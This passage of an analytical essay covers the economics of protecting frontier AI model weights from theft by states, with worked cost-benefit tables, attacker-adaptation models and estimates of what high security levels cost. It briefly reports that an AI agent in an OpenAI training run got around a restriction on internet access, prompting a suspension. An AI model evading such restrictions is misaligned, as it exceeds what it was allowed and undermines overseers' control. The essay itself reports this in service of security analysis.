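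Nobody knows which pattern fits real attacks. The one piece of evidence usually cited is a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* notes that the study compared that family only with their first one, and that several other functions would have produced the same data. Oddly, under the second family, no amount of spending lowers the chance of success for an attack that is certain to succeed today, which matters to anyone worried about states.

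### Why protection may come in steps

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes a "weakest-link" game in which a network is only as safe as its least protected member. The same formula fits the earlier example of a state with three routes to the weights, none of which is worth blocking alone.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model's weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but this relies on a protected area of a separate processor, and an attacker who breaks into that area gets past the isolation. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks. Even a chip that runs only authorised operations could leak the weights if an attacker combined several of those operations in the right order. A company that fixed only one of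 these problems might gain very little against a state.

Some measures do give gradually more protection as they are tightened. A lower limit on outgoing data makes a theft take proportionately longer, and Brundage imagines a company adjusting the balance between security and convenience according to how sensitive a model is. Partial defences also cost the attacker money. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) was unsure whether companies would reach level 5 in time but had no doubt they could make attacks much more expensive.

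### The price of one step

Suppose a state has a 50% chance of stealing the weights, which may be more realistic than the 20% used so far. A $12 billion package of measures would cut the chance to 10%, but anything less than the whole package would leave it at 50%.

| Loss counted | Harm averted | Cost per dollar averted | Lowest factor that requires the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's, $10 billion | $4 billion | $3.00 | 3 |
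| Everyone's, $100 billion | $40 billion | $0.30 | 1 |

A company that counts only its own loss should refuse the package under the net-benefit rule, and has to buy it only if the disproportion factor is 3 or more. If it counts everyone's loss, the package has a net benefit of $28 billion, so the company should buy it without applying any factor. With smooth breach functions, a higher factor raised the budget gradually. Here the budget jumps from zero to $12 billion when the factor reaches 3, and stays there at higher factors.

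As with any measures that work only in combination, the company has to price the whole step, and it may not know how large the step is. Suppose its engineers think the amount needed is equally likely to be $12 billion or $20 billion. Spending $12 billion then averts $20 billion of harm on average, a net benefit of $8 billion. Spending $20 billion averts $40 billion in either case, a net benefit of $20 billion. The larger budget is better, even though $8 billion of it may turn out to be unnecessary, because a budget that falls just short averts nothing. This argument needs no disproportion factor either, but it depends on $20 billion being enough. If the chance of that is below 50%, the company should not spend the money.

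### When nothing reduces the risk

No disproportion factor or higher estimate of the loss can justify a measure that averts no harm, such as a block on only one of several routes. Arguments about catastrophe raise the value of each percentage point of risk removed, but not the number of points a defence removes. But if the measure lowered the chance of theft even slightly, from 50% to 49.9%, it would avert $100 million of expected harm to society as a whole, and a factor of 10 would justify spending up to $1 billion on it.

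The remaining option is not to hold the asset. Gordon and Loeb don't consider this, because in their model the firm already has the information and decides only how to protect it. Suppose the asset would earn its owner $20 billion and give users $10 billion more in value than they pay.

| Choice | Company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model without the package | $15 billion | −$35 billion | −$20 billion |
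| Hold it with the package | $7 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
| Don't hold it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Society as a whole, including the company, does best if the company buys the protection package. If no package works, society does best if the company gives up the model. In either case, the company itself does best by keeping the model unprotected.

The net-benefit rule therefore recommends giving up the model only if someone counts outside harm and treats giving it up as an option. The attacker rule requires giving it up whenever the company can't resist the attacker it has named. The British framework is less clear. HSE rules out an intolerable risk whatever the benefits. But if the outside harm were spread over the world's population, as in the earlier calculation, each person's risk would stay below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, even at a 50% chance of theft. A British regulator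 would have to object to the total harm instead.

A model's owner has options between using it freely and deleting it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small, very secure facilities that could take in a model if its owner discovered after training that it needed protection. RAND's design for such a facility allows only limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. The owner would lose some of the model's value by moving it there but keep the rest.

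### Attackers who adapt

The $12 billion step assumes that the state makes one attempt at one company. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker can keep trying, and moderate protection leads it to try more often. In the earlier illustration, an unprotected firm faces about 1.9 attempts, each with a 75% chance of success. If the firm spends 2.2 units to cut that chance to 24%, the attacker makes 3.7 attempts and still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker stops only when the firm has spent about 6.9 units.

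Each unit of spending between zero and 6.9 lowers the overall chance of a breach by about 13 or 14 percentage points. Spending has diminishing returns against a single attempt, but the attacker's response makes the overall returns nearly constant. This is the all-or-nothing case again, which is why the best budget in that illustration deters the attacker completely.

In their formulas, the cost of deterring the example theft depends heavily on the attacker's own costs. Suppose the state gains $100 billion from a theft and, under the first breach function, each attempt has a 20% chance of success before the company spends anything on protection. If each attempt costs the state $1 billion, the company can deter it for about $9.6 billion, which averts about $95.5 billion of expected loss. If each attempt costs only $100 million, deterrence costs about $99.6 billion, as much as the harm it averts.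 A defence that makes each attempt more expensive, for instance by exposing the methods an intelligence service has used, may therefore be worth more than one that only lowers the chance of success.

A state could also steal something other than the weights. RAND's report on the know-how behind AI models lists 44 ways of attacking it. If distillation or stolen know-how would let the state do half the harm anyway, the $12 billion package averts $20 billion instead of $40 billion. The package is still worth buying as long as these other routes would allow less than 70% of the harm. Brundage doubted in 2025 that distillation could do that much, and argued that algorithmic secrets are useful mainly to those who have the chips to exploit them. Weights are also easier to guard than know-how. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible", because nobody can memorise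 terabytes or pass them on in conversation.

Or the state could rob someone else. Suppose two developers hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 50% chance of being robbed.

| Who buys the $12 billion package | Chance of at least one theft if the state tries both | Chance if it tries only the easier target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 50% |
| One | 55% | 50% |
| Both | 19% | 10% |

If the state picks the easier target, the first developer to spend $12 billion gives the public no benefit, and the second developer's $12 billion brings a 40-point reduction, so each should want the other to spend first. If a common minimum requires both to spend, their combined $24 billion averts between $40 billion and $56 billion of harm.

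Published ratings could make the problem worse. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, adapt the Gordon-Loeb model to a planned Japanese scheme that gives companies three to five stars for security. They assume that attackers read the ratings and avoid highly rated firms, but the ratings would also show thieves which firms to try. Their simulations suggest that generous subsidies for the lowest rating can leave companies stuck there. They chose the inputs, so this is a warning and not a forecast. Still, a rule that mainly rewarded AI developers for reaching level 3 could leave them at a level that doesn't stop states.

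### How long the benefit lasts

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, which limits how long a stolen copy is worth having. Suppose the $100 billion loss assumes the thief keeps the advantage for two years, with the harm spread evenly over that time. If the advantage lasts only four months, the loss falls to about $17 billion, and the $12 billion package averts $6.7 billion of it. The package now passes the test at a disproportion factor of 2 but not at 1.

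The loss could be larger than that, and a thief starting a pandemic within the four months is only one possible reason. The lag describes general ability, but the model most worth stealing may have a dangerous skill that its owner never releases and that open models take longer to match. Thiergart and colleagues also designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, where a head start of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

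Buildings and procedures also outlast a single model. If the $12 billion package protects four successive models, each with the same four-month advantage and risk, it costs $3 billion per model and averts $6.7 billion each time. The short life of a lead is therefore a stronger argument against measures a company must buy again for every model than against a secure building.

### What levels 4 and 5 cost

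Public estimates are scarce. Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, expects full-scale level 5 facilities to need "tens of billions" of dollars and wants the US government to own them, but gives no breakdown. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for level 4. If a facility cost $30 billion and protected one model whose theft would do $100 billion of harm, it would have to cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points to pass the gross disproportion test at a factor of 1, or by 3 points at a factor of 10. If several developers shared the facility, each would need a much smaller reduction.

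Slower research may be a bigger drawback than the expense. AI Lab Watch thinks it would also be prohibitively expensive to reach level 5 in less than about two years, though it says this is an impression from talking to security specialists. Some of the slowdown would come from the draft level 5 standard's requirement that two people be present for unescorted access to the most sensitive areas. Staff would also have to carry encrypted drives between sites that needed to exchange more data than the limit on outgoing traffic allows, which might reduce training across several sites to something like a daily exchange of updates by courier.

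Thiergart adds that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that government clearances take too long for an industry that employs many foreign engineers.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. The study is about how quickly countries can connect data centres to power, so it doesn't show that security would cause such a delay.

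### Is a lost lead a cost?

When a safety measure only postpones income, HSE lets a company count little more than the lost interest as a cost. HSE's example is an oil platform that shuts down for the work while the oil stays in the field. If a company counts lost production as a cost, HSE also expects it to show that doing the work during planned downtime wouldn't change the result.

Suppose security work delays a model by six months, and the model would otherwise earn $1 billion a month for ten months before rivals matched it. If the delay only postpones that $10 billion, it costs about $175 million at HSE's minimum discount rate of 3.5% a year. But rivals will keep working during the delay. If they catch up on the original date, the company loses six of its ten months of earnings, or $6 billion. That is 34 times as much, and it would raise the cost of the $12 billion package by half.

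For a frontier model, the second calculation is usually more accurate, and HSE lets a company count production it can't recover. But HSE's point about planned downtime also applies, because a developer that builds the protection into its next data centre, or installs it between training runs, may avoid most of the delay.

If a company loses its lead and its customers move to a rival with an equally good product, the rival gains most of what the company loses, so the public may lose very little. The public loses more if the rival is less careful or works for a hostile state. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists extending America's lead over China as a way to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage risks. People who think a Chinese lead would be harmless, or better, won't count losing that lead as a loss, and the calculation can't settle that disagreement.

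Theft can also destroy a lead. Suppose a country's best developer is four months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. With a 50% chance of theft, the expected lead is two months. The $12 billion package cuts that chance to 10%, which raises the expected lead to 3.6 months if the package causes no delay. Security could therefore delay the developer by about 1.8 months and still leave it with an expected lead of two months.

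### What companies did in 2026

Companies' decisions give some evidence of these costs. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This suggests that one of the more cautious developers considered stopping alone too expensive. But the pledge covered safeguards of every kind, so the change doesn't show how much of the expense came from securing model weights.

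In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported pausing some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August and holding back its largest planned run until the 28th. In September it suspended training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

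Both halts were meant to control OpenAI's own agents, not to keep thieves out. They show that a leading developer can bear weeks of delay when the danger is visible and embarrassing. A state that quietly copies the weights creates no such pressure, and a two-week halt sets research back far less than a permanent slowdown would.

### Too costly, or affordable?

Brundage sets out the case against strong protection before rejecting part of it. A company whose security slowed its research by half, or drove its researchers to a competitor, could not survive in the market. Some measures, such as requiring security clearances in an industry that depends on foreign staff, might even destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. Because companies can't easily prove how secure they are, each also has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners. Thiergart and colleagues admit that some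 of the technology needed for strong protection doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

Brundage thinks protection is affordable if it covers only the weights of the most capable models. Almost nobody at an AI company needs direct access to the weights, so the company can lock them away while staff use the model through a controlled interface. He compares the weights with the private keys behind internet commerce, which billions of people rely on and which their owners routinely keep safe. Governments and companies could also share research on secure hardware and software, so no firm pays for all of it. His argument seems right about theft of weights, but it leaves the know-how exposed, and his critics can reply that a state will steal whichever is easier to get.

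Nevo and the level 5 task force avoid part of the dispute by separating the ability to protect a model from the decision to use that ability. Suppose $4 billion of the $12 billion package pays for parts that take years, such as the building and special chips, and there is a 30% chance that the company will have a model dangerous enough to need the package. Buying everything now costs $12 billion and averts $12 billion of harm on average, so it breaks even. Buying the slow parts now and the rest only if needed costs $6.4 billion on average and averts the same harm.

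That plan depends on the company recognising the danger early enough to finish the defences before anyone steals the model. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that, on the industry's current path, level 5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research. If so, the model most worth stealing would exist before the company finished its defences.
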